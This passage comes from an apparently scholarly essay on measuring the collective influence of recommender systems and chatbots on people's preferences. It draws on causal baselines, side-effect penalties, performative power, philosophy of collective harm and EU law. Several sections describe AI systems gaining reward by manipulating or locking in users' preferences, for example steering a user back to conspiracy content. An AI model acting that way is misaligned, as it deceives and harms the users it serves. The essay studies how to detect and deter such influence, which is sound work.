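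Farquhar and colleagues' method is stricter. It uses the default value of Ana's preferences wherever anything later depends on them, so it scores Ben as if her preferences had never changed. But Ben's own preferences now count as ordinary state, like loyalty, so the system has an incentive to push him directly. It can also still influence him through Ana in ways that don't depend on her preferences. If she forwards him a political clip that doesn't interest her, using the default value for her preferences doesn't block that influence, and pushing her is worth 0.8 again.

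Protecting both users isn't enough if the designer uses user-level baselines. Ben's user-level baseline is what he would be like if the system had left him alone but had still pushed Ana, which is 0.8. His clicks count at that level, so training still rewards the system for pushing Ana. The designer could avoid this by judging what the system shows Ana only by Ana's score. The system would then have no incentive to move Ben through Ana, but none to avoid it either, because training would neither reward nor penalize the 0.8 change in Ben.

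The baseline in the last row removes the incentive. The designer treats everyone's preferences as a single delicate state and replaces it with the course it would take if the default policy served both users. Ben's value is then $Y(0;\mathbf{0})$ instead of $Y(0;\mathbf{1})$, and nothing the system shows Ana can alter it. Farquhar and colleagues' proof covers this case without changes. They delete every arrow into the delicate state from the system's actions or the rest of the state, so the actions can't affect the reward through the delicate state. The deleted arrows include the one for the forwarded clip, because it ends in Ben's preferences. The proof is the same however many people the delicate state describes.

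Their recommender simulation already used a population-wide baseline, since the delicate state covered every type of user and, in the policy baseline, a random recommender served them all. But the types did not influence each other's tastes, so the simulation couldn't show what a population baseline adds.

To run the default policy forward with real users, the designer would have to know how strongly people influence one another. Using everyone's recorded starting preferences as the baseline avoids this, since it requires no map of friendships. If the default is the platform's previous recommender, the designer also has to estimate which clicks it would have collected by itself. Its behaviour in a live test is a poor guide to those clicks because of the pooled learning that Luo and colleagues warn about.

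### Why side effects remain

A path-specific system still changes people's preferences by accident, so it is safe only if those preferences are stable, meaning that such changes are unlikely to do harm. When users influence one another, stability depends on the group as well as on each person. Suppose recommendations directly raise everyone's interest in politics by 0.1, and each person's interest also rises by 0.8 of the average rise among their friends. The total rise is then 0.5, and if the fraction is 0.9 instead, the total is 1. People who hardly respond to the system itself could therefore still end up far from where they started.

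Farquhar and colleagues thought political beliefs were fairly stable partly because people are influenced in many directions. But a system that serves everyone can accidentally push them all the same way, for instance if the stories people click on most also frighten them. These pushes add up instead of cancelling out. To discourage them, a designer has to penalize the system for changing people, regardless of why the change happens.

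### What to charge for

The most direct charge is on the distance between the population as it is and the population under the default policy. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use for side effects generally, the system's reward becomes

$$r - \lambda\, d(\text{actual population},\ \text{default population})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ is the distance and $\lambda$ sets the price. This corrects the undercounting in the earlier example of friends with $\beta=0.8$, where pushing everyone earned 2.5 clicks per user and the user-level penalty was only 1. Measured from the population baseline, each user has moved by 5, so the penalty is 5 and the push no longer pays.

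The penalty also depends on how distance from the baseline is measured. One simple measure is how hard it would be for the agent to restore the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show that such a penalty reaches its maximum after a single irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. On a platform, permanently changing a million minds would be penalized no more than changing one. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, penalizes any loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world, averaged over all states. This penalty grows with the damage, and combined with the stepwise inaction baseline it avoided the bad incentives they tested for in small grid worlds.

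Relative reachability could work badly on people, however, because it measures which states the agent can bring about. A system that made its users easier to persuade could steer them to more states of opinion than before, and relative reachability doesn't penalize such gains. A related measure, *attainable utility*, takes a set of possible goals and penalizes any increase or decrease in how well the agent could pursue them. It would count making users easier to persuade as a side effect.

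Another option is to charge each action for its effect on everybody. Researchers who train groups of cooperating agents use a similar device called a difference reward, which compares the group's result with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently:

$$D_i = G(\mathbf{a}) - G(\mathbf{a}\ \text{with}\ a_i\ \text{replaced by a default})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of all actions, $a_i$ is one of them, and $G$ is the result for the whole group. For a recommender, $a_i$ would be what the system shows Ana, and $G$ would be the total change in all users, including Ana and Ben. Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline makes the same kind of comparison over time, replacing only the agent's latest action.

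The learning system can use this charge to identify which recommendation to change. The charge also requires predicting only a small departure from the present, which is easier than simulating a world where the system served nobody. As in the earlier examples, the charges add up to the right total for friends who amplify one another, but they can add up to zero for a norm with a threshold.

Effects measured one showing at a time can also add up to more than the actual change. In the earlier example of a campaign video, enthusiasm rose by 1 among the half of the community who saw it and fell by 1 among the other half. Each showing raised the viewer's enthusiasm by 2 and lowered everyone else's slightly, by a total of 2. Adding up the sizes of these effects gives an average of 2 per person, although nobody's enthusiasm changed by more than 1. If the designer keeps the plus and minus signs,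 the total is 0.

A designer could instead compare summaries of the two populations, such as the average opinion and how widely opinions vary. This is easier because nobody has to work out what a particular person would have been like. A sample from a comparable town without the system might be enough. The table shows what such summaries miss, using the standard deviation to measure spread.

| What happens | Average distance each person moves | Change in the mean | Change in the spread |
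|---|---|---|---|
| Friends raise everyone's interest from 0 to 5 | 5 | +5 | 0 |
| Half of a community moves up by 1 and half moves down by 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Two equal camps at 0 and 1 meet in the middle | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Two equal camps at 0 and 1 swap opinions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean alone misses three of the four changes. The spread shows whether a community has divided or become more alike, the latter being the worry raised by the AI-assisted stories that resembled one another. But a system required to keep the spread constant could make some people more extreme while others converged. No summary of the whole distribution detects the swap, because it leaves the distribution unchanged. This is a flaw if the designer wants to protect each person's control over her own views, since everybody has been affected, but not if the aim is to protect the variety of opinion in a society.

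### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, developed a population measure for use in competition policy. A firm's performative power is the most that it could change its participants, on average, by changing its algorithm:

$$P = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[d(y_i,\,y_i^{f})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants, and $f$ ranges over the actions open to the firm. The data on participant $i$ are $y_i$ as things stand and would be $y_i^{f}$ if the firm took action $f$. The distance between the two is $d$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. To study radicalisation, for example, an investigator could let $y_i$ be the time viewer $i$ spends watching radical videos.

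The definition does not need the no-interference assumption. An action such as a new ranking model applies to the whole platform, so $y_i^{f}$ describes a participant whose friends also have the new model. Suppose the friends with $\beta=0.8$ have reached an interest of 5, and the firm could switch everyone to a default policy under which they would return to 0. The firm's performative power is then at least 5, whereas withdrawing the system from one user would show a change of 1 in that user's interest.

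Hardt and colleagues assume no interference when they estimate performative power from existing studies. They report that a search advertisement gets 0.0048 more clicks per display in the first slot than it would in the second, a 21% rise over the second slot's average of about 0.023. To conclude that the search company's power is at least 0.0048, they assume that the advertisements one viewer sees do not affect what another viewer clicks on.

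If friends amplify one another's responses, the estimate is still a valid lower bound, though a loose one, but it may not be a lower bound if effects cancel out, as they did when a whole class used the AI tutor.

Performative power also starts from the present, so it measures how much a firm could still change people, not how much it already has. However, if the firm could serve everyone the default, its performative power is at least the average distance people would move after that switch. Low power therefore means that switching to the default would not change people much. This could be because the firm never influenced them, or because its influence has become permanent.

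The measure also limits the incentive to change people. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, a firm can predict people better either by learning what they are like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best strategy that includes steering beats ordinary learning by at most $4LP$, where $L$ is how sharply the firm's prediction error responds to changes in the data. A regulator could therefore weaken the incentive by reducing a firm's power, without deciding how people's preferences ought to have developed.

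The bound covers only what the firm gains from steering, so it doesn't limit accidental change. Hardt and colleagues also stress that showing harm requires further argument beyond showing power. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same population, whatever happened before. The Music Lab experiment is a reason to doubt this, since the same website with the same songs produced eight different charts.

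In a simplified market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly can have considerable performative power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because users can easily switch between them. But both firms might still influence their users in the same direction, and an investigator who examined one firm at a time would find little power in either.

### The default policy is a treatment too

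A population baseline is only as neutral as its default policy, and the 2022 simulations used random recommendations as that default. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) measures the effect of such recommendations on real users. For a month, an Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm.

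Users with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform and saw, on average, 27% fewer "toxic" posts, meaning posts that software had classed as abusive and political. Among them, those who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer than similar users with the algorithm, who saw 38 in the month, but those who had previously seen the fewest saw more, about 13 compared with 10. The users who cut back most on the platform reported spending more time on other apps.

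Giving everyone a random feed is therefore still an intervention. Some people would see more abuse than they would in a personalised feed, and others would leave for another company's algorithm. If designers treated this as the natural course, they would penalise a personalised system for any change in its gentler users' preferences that came from sparing them that abuse.

Kalra found no detectable difference in political attitudes after the month, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. That suggests the default may affect political attitudes less than it affects what people see, at least over a short period.

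But the experiment could not show the effect of giving everyone random recommendations, because 99% of users did not receive them. Kalra argues that spillover was minimal, since users of this platform rarely follow one another and creators had no reason to change their posts for 1% of the audience. If every feed were random, creators could no longer gain a bigger audience by tailoring posts to the algorithm, and they might post different things. The experiment comes close to measuring the user-level baseline, but the population baseline would have to include the creators' response.

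### Baselines that go out of date

Comparing people's preferences with a record from before the system's launch requires no default policy, but it also counts changes that the system did not cause, and these accumulate every year. After ten years, many of the platform's users would have joined since the launch, so there would be no earlier record of their preferences.

The record may also reflect the influence of earlier recommenders. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that users and algorithms continually adapt to each other, so measuring behaviour at a single moment cannot show how that behaviour came about.

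Updating the record regularly would not fully solve this. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe how a system trained on a person's initial preferences can cause what they call reward lock-in. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the designers record his preferences. The system will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he happens to lose interest, it will steer him back to it. If the designers ask him again later, he will probably say he wants more of the same. When a whole population's preferences are locked in, people also confirm one another's answers.

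### How much change to allow

Even with an accurate population baseline, the designer must decide how much departure from it to permit. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful in many settings.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | The system gains by changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
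| Final reward | The person she becomes by the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so any successful manipulation is justified |
| Initial reward | The person she was at the start | Lock-in, and possible misery if her first wishes turn out badly |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the system | The system cannot help her improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
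| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is, provided the system does not alter her development | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is, one step at a time | The system is less capable and still chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
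| ParetoUD | Every version of her, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Their model describes one person, although they suggest extending it to the changing preferences of a group. Several of the problems would get worse in a group. With the real-time objective, the system takes two steps to recover the reward it loses by converting Bob. If Bob has converted a friend by the second step, and the system loses no reward for that conversion, it is already 100 points ahead.

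ParetoUD would become stricter, because every version of every user would have to approve. If each of a million users had an independent one-in-a-million chance of having some version that objects, the chance that nobody objects would be only 37%.

One objection to the population baseline is that it also penalizes the system for the effects people have on one another, which a user-level baseline mostly avoids. When the friends' interest in politics rises by 5, the system's push accounts for 1 and their conversations for the other 4. Suppose acceptance of a minority grew because its members had met sympathetic people through the platform, and those people had talked to their families. The penalty would be highest where people talked to one another most, and a strong penalty would teach the system to avoid anything that might start such conversations. If the penalty measured the distance from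 a world without the system at every step, the system could even reduce it by working against a movement that had begun on the platform, just as Krakovna and colleagues' agent puts the vase back on the conveyor belt.

The designer could penalize changes less when people pass them on in conversation. But a system's manipulation also spreads this way, so the penalty would again miss most of the manipulation's effect. To separate the two cases, the designer would have to judge whether people changed their minds for reasons they would accept, which can't be determined from a causal baseline. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about individuals, where they see a choice between a cautious system that adds little and a more useful one whose designers have decided which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably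 without a theory of how to do it.

### Human deliberation as the reference

Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, replace the standard of no influence with a kind of influence that many people consider legitimate. Their reference is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. The change in their answers is an estimate of how the public's views would shift if people had the time and information to think an issue through.

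Hewitt and colleagues took the results of four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, elections, climate policy and AI chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 people in the US and asked most of them to discuss one group of these proposals with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter of the participants talked to the model about travel instead. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

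About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 for the political proposals and 1.30 for those about chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, and the association was statistically significant for both sets of questions. The researchers found no such association among people who talked about travel.

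A designer who compared only average opinions would have missed a difference in the spread of opinion. The spread narrowed by 0.13 in the deliberative polls and widened by 0.10 to 0.11 after the AI conversations, although the widening was not significantly different from that in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 in the polls and did not change detectably after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

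Under this standard, a system that shifted opinion the way deliberation does would receive little or no penalty, whereas a no-influence baseline would penalize the whole shift. But Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. A model could produce the same shift by worse means, or a different shift because it gave people better information. The briefing materials reflect their writers' choices, and the standard comes from Western liberal democracy. It also goes out of date, and the researchers left out questions on issues such as immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. No deliberative poll exists for most of what a recommender or companion chatbot might change, such as someone's taste in videos or how often they confide in friends.

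The comparison is also between different social situations, because people in a deliberative poll influence one another, while people in the experiment each talked to a model alone. The poll's organisers arrange the discussions so that participants hear opposing views. The researchers running the experiment did not measure what happened when participants discussed the proposals with friends afterwards. The closest test of a population baseline would be to let groups of chatbot users talk among themselves and then survey them again.

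The six models influenced opinion in very similar ways, even though participants rated the conversations quite differently. Suppose a regulator asked what the public would think if one of these chatbots did not exist but the other five did. Many of its users would probably switch to a competitor that moved their views in much the same direction. Measured against that population baseline, the chatbot would appear to have almost no influence, and so would each of the others.

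## If no single user's treatment makes a difference, what is the system answerable for?

When six chatbots influence people in the same way, each can seem to have no influence. The same can happen with a system's treatment of each user. In the earlier example, a system persuaded 70 of 100 people to accept a practice when 51 were enough to change the norm. None of the 70 treatments made a difference by itself, but together they changed the norm. Philosophers have long argued about cases like this, mostly involving voters, polluters and shoppers.

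### Acts that together do harm

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If one of them had held fire, he would still have died, so if we count only the difference each act made, neither gunman harmed him. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejected that conclusion in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that an act that does no harm by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

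Parfit needed a rule for who belongs to the set, because otherwise we could add a passer-by to the two gunmen and conclude that all three together killed the man. His rule selects the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. For the norm, that group is 20 treatments, since removing 20 of the 70 leaves 50. Any 20 will do, so each of the 70 belongs to some smallest group and, on this view, can be wrong.

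Parfit rejected the view that each member of a group is responsible for an equal share of the result. He imagined four people whose combined weight can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. If we credit each of them with 25 lives, that view implies that someone who could save ten other people by herself should join the lift instead, even when another volunteer is ready to take her place. Her joining would save no additional miners, and the ten others would die. The same objection applies to holding the system responsible for a seventieth of the changed norm per user.

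Parfit (1988) later wrote, in a rough draft called *What We Together Do*, that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. The draft defends act consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its own consequences. It also separates objective from subjective rightness, which leaves room to criticise the gunmen. A gunman who can't be sure that the other will fire risks causing a death that would not otherwise happen, even if his shot turns out to make no difference.

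### Small chances of a large effect

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) calls this problem embarrassing for consequentialists because they should be at their best where only results matter. His solution, which Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross share, is that an act that probably changes nothing may have a small chance of changing a lot. If a shop orders chickens in batches of 25, most purchases don't affect the farm, but one in 25 triggers a new order, so each purchase accounts for one chicken on average.

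The same reasoning can make a user-by-user penalty work. Suppose a designer doesn't know how many of the other 99 people in Ana's community will accept the practice and treats every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely. There is a 1 in 100 chance that exactly 50 accept it, in which case persuading Ana changes the norm for all 100 people. On average, then, persuading her changes the norm for one person. This assumption could fit a platform that serves many separate communities, if some are close to the threshold and others are not.

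The answer is very different when the designer can roughly predict the total. If the system persuades each person independently with probability 0.7, the chance that exactly 50 of the other 99 accept the practice is about 1 in 46,000. The expected number of people affected by persuading Ana falls to 0.002, although the norm will almost certainly change for all 100.

Critics of Kagan's argument make a similar point about meat. Shops and suppliers hold spare stock and throw some away, so a well-informed shopper might have reason to think that production is nowhere near the point where one more purchase would change it. His defenders reply that shoppers rarely know this much. A large platform often does, because it can test its system on a few communities before launching it everywhere, so the appeal to small chances is weakest for the systems with the most data.

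The philosopher Julia Nefsky objects more fundamentally that some harms have no trigger at all. In another of Parfit's cases, which *What Is the Point of Helping?* adapts, many people can relieve a crowd of wounded people by pooling their water. Each person's contribution, shared among all the wounded, is too small for anyone to feel. If there is no exact point at which a few more drops make unbearable thirst bearable, no contribution has a small chance of a large effect to put into the calculation. *What Is the Point of Helping?* agrees with Nefsky and calls the appeal to small chances untenable. It also reports that some philosophers accept that nobody acts wrongly in such cases, and see the cases as unfortunate failures of coordination.

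Nefsky's alternative, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* and earlier papers, is that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, so long as the act is not superfluous. When the system persuaded Ana, too few people might still have accepted the practice for the norm to change, so persuading her was not superfluous and helped to change it. This gives a reason to object to her treatment, but a designer who wants a penalty also needs to know how large to make it, and Nefsky's notion of helping doesn't determine that.

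### Degree of responsibility

Computer scientists have proposed an amount. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote decided the result, but it seems wrong to call the voters irrelevant, and also wrong to hold each as responsible as if the vote had been 6–5. They define a voter's *degree of responsibility* as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

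where $k$ is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before hers became decisive. In the 11–0 election, changing five other votes makes the result 6–5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 election $k$ is 0, and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

Ana would become decisive for the norm only if 19 of the other persuaded people were removed. Her treatment therefore has a degree of 1/20, and so does each of the others.

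| People the system persuaded | Others to remove before one user is decisive | Degree for each treatment | Sum over all treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| 52 | 1 | 1/2 | 26 |
| 70 | 19 | 1/20 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 49 | 1/50 | 2 |

When the system persuades one person more than necessary, each treatment's degree of responsibility now halves instead of dropping to zero. But the sum in the last column still falls as the system persuades more people, so a penalty proportional to these degrees would be smaller for persuading the whole community than for persuading a bare majority. The degrees measure how close each act came to being decisive and were not meant to add up to the whole effect.

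Degrees of responsibility also respond to uncertainty better than expected effects do. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what it knows. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but since none of them knew who had the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the system persuades each person with probability 0.7, its degree of blame for persuading Ana is about 0.05, whereas its chance of tipping the norm by persuading her was 1 in 46,000.

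The formula depends only on the smallest change that would make someone decisive, so it can hide large differences between people. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which either players 1 and 3 or players 2 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome. All three get a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. On a platform, player 3 might be a celebrity whose support is necessary to establish a new norm, and players 1 and 2 might be ordinary users, either of whom could provide the remaining support.

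The paper instead uses the Shapley value from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average difference she makes when she joins, over every order in which the players could be added one at a time. The celebrity gets 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. These values always add up to the whole effect, which makes them more suitable for a penalty. But when everyone has equal influence, as among the 70, each treatment gets 1/70, which is the equal division that Parfit's miners example was meant to discredit.

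Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares his approach with a simpler legal test for causation, Richard Wright's NESS test. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Ana and any 50 of the other persuaded people form such a set, since the set would fall short without her. The same is true of each persuaded person, so all 70 treatments count as causes of the new norm.

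### One policy, many users

Each of Parfit's two gunmen can say that the other would have killed the victim anyway. A company that runs one system can't shift responsibility to someone else in this way. It could say that the norm would have changed even if its system hadn't persuaded Ana, but that would be true only because the same system persuaded the other 69 people.

All 70 treatments follow from one policy, so the policy is the choice to evaluate. If the company had chosen a policy that persuaded nobody, all the treatments would have changed and the old norm would have survived. Changing the policy is decisive on its own in a causal graph that includes it, so the policy's degree of responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern define it, is 1. The degree of 1/20 comes from a graph that contains only the separate treatments. The policy's effect is the total effect, measured from the population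 baseline.

AI developers have started to use this idea. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, introduced *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its chatbot and that it uses in training. The document says Claude's decisions about how to answer are more like policies than individual choices, because many people with different purposes send similar messages. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. Anthropic mainly has misuse in mind, as with a question about dangerous gases that most people ask out of curiosity. It adds that thinking about policies helps when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

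The exercise assumes that the effects on the 1,000 people add up. If one in 1,000 would misuse an answer, the harm is one person's misuse, whatever the others do. When an answer affects a norm, the harm depends on how many of the 1,000 change their minds and whom they know, which a chatbot can't work out by considering each person separately. It would need to estimate how the group would change if everyone received the answer and then talked about it.

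The policy view also leaves open what counts as one policy. Companies usually choose between an update and the current version, rather than between a finished system and none. Suppose successive versions of a chatbot persuade 45, 49, 53 and 70 people in the community. If each version is compared with the one before, only the third changes the norm, and the last appears to have no effect on it despite persuading the most people. To avoid this, a designer would have to treat the whole series as one policy and compare it with a default from before the series began.

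### When another system would have done the same

With several systems, a company can again argue that the change would have happened anyway. But suppose two chatbots serve 35 people each, all 70 accept the practice, and the norm again changes once 51 people accept it. If one company withdrew its chatbot and its users used no other, only 35 people would accept the practice and the old norm would survive. Each company's policy then determines whether the norm changes, and holding each responsible for its total effect would count the same change twice.

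If the users instead switched to the other chatbot, which gives the same advice, all 70 would still accept the practice, so each company's total effect on the norm would be zero. Only 16 of the 35 need to switch for this to hold, so one user's choice of where to go next can change a company's measured effect from the entire norm to zero.

Degrees of responsibility are more stable. If all users would switch to a competitor, each of two companies has a degree of 1/2, because its policy would be decisive if the other company were gone. With six companies, each would have a degree of 1/6. Parfit's original argument implies that the companies do wrong together if the change is a harm. An act consequentialist would have to ask whether one company's withdrawal might change the others' policies, which is possible in an industry whose few leading firms copy one another.

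A regulator could set one population baseline for all the chatbots together by asking what people would think if a default policy had served every user of every chatbot. That would show the combined effect but not how to divide it among the companies. The Shapley value, one way to divide it, would assign half to each of two identical companies. If both chatbots were built on the same underlying model, that model's developer would again be a single decision-maker whose policy was decisive.

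### When people choose to use the system

A company might argue that because users choose to adopt a chatbot, they are responsible for what follows. Anthropic's constitution gives some weight to this kind of argument. It lists consent among the factors that affect how much a potential harm should count, as when someone wants information that could harm only themselves. It also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free action.

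A company can justify less by pointing to users' consent when users influence one another. The 70 people in the example chose to use the chatbot, but the 30 who did not accept the practice now live under a norm they had no part in choosing. Even the users agreed to less than the total effect. The students who wanted payment to quit TikTok by themselves, but would have paid for everyone to quit, had agreed to use the app but not to everyone around them using it.

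Users' choice still seems to matter to how much a company should answer for. Suppose one company installs its chatbot on every phone and sets it to give relationship advice unasked, while another gives advice only to people who seek out its chatbot and ask. If the same 70 people end up accepting the practice, the two policies have the same total effect, so a causal baseline can't distinguish them. Most people would probably still hold the first company more responsible.

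### What the developers' documents ask for

Anthropic's constitution says that because Claude talks to many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. It asks Claude to favour approaches that help people weigh evidence for themselves, and to avoid fostering excessive dependence on AI or a "homogenization of views". It also warns that Claude's mistakes can be duplicated across conversations.

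The document takes two positions on whether an act matters when others would do the same. It lists low counterfactual impact as a reason to worry less about a harm, for instance when a request concerns freely available information. But it also asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. One soldier's refusal may change nothing if the others obey. The reason to refuse comes from what the soldiers do together, much as in Parfit's original argument. Anthropic applies this reasoning to seizures of power. For ordinary influence on opinion, it makes the weaker request that Claude be mindful of its reach, and it gives no baseline for checking the result.

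OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is organised around five values in the version of 29 October 2026, published in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is human agency, which, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, means that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section, added in October 2025, that discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. These rules protect individual users, and they would also limit collective influence to the extent that it begins with pressure on individuals.

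Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes two other parts of the Spec that are relevant to groups. OpenAI has kept its guidance that models should answer objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not infer one from what they think the person wants to hear. Models that follow this are less likely to push groups of users further apart. Under a new principle, models should also follow relevant social norms. This works as a guide only while the norms are independent of the models, because a model that had helped make a practice normal could later treat the norm as a reason to encourage it.

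The two companies also differ on who should think about society as a whole. In a March 2026 post about the Spec, OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which its models should not pursue on their own initiative. Anthropic asks the model itself to keep its societal influence in mind. OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage for thresholds, because a company can compare whole populations, while a chatbot has access to only one conversation. A chatbot that tried to correct the spread of opinion in a country would also be steering people. But the arrangement works only if the company measures effects across the population. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for giving persuasion and manipulation a lower priority in its safety framework. One outside researcher defended the change, partly on the grounds that such risks are difficult to evaluate before release. Effects that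 appear only after many people have talked to one another are even harder to evaluate.

Neither document guarantees how the models behave. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude and its constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

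Rules for customers cover some cases that a model can't recognise from inside a conversation. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, a French advertising firm used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites. Removing any one article would have made no noticeable difference to the public, and many might have looked like ordinary journalism. Anthropic's usage policy from 12 November 2026 puts its rules against deceptive political and commercial operations in a single section, so that Anthropic can judge the campaign as a whole instead of each article.

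### Groups and systemic risk in EU law

European law uses both individual and collective standards. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", where this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Comparing their decision with the one they would otherwise have taken amounts to using a no-agent baseline. The harm may fall on someone other than the person whose behaviour changed, which would cover people like the 30 who live under the new norm. But the ban requires one of these techniques, so it would not apply to a chatbot that changed a norm by giving everyone the same sincere advice.

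The Act's separate rules on *systemic risk* concern the most capable general-purpose models. The rules define this risk partly by a model's reach and by foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole that can spread at scale. The definition does not require a measurable effect on any single user.

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, comes closest to the policy-level view. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including their recommender systems. The risks it lists include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The law does not specify a baseline, so a platform could assess its system against the previous version, against a chronological feed or without any baseline.

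The same law requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. A user who picks that version gets her user-level baseline, but no setting on her account can give her the population baseline.
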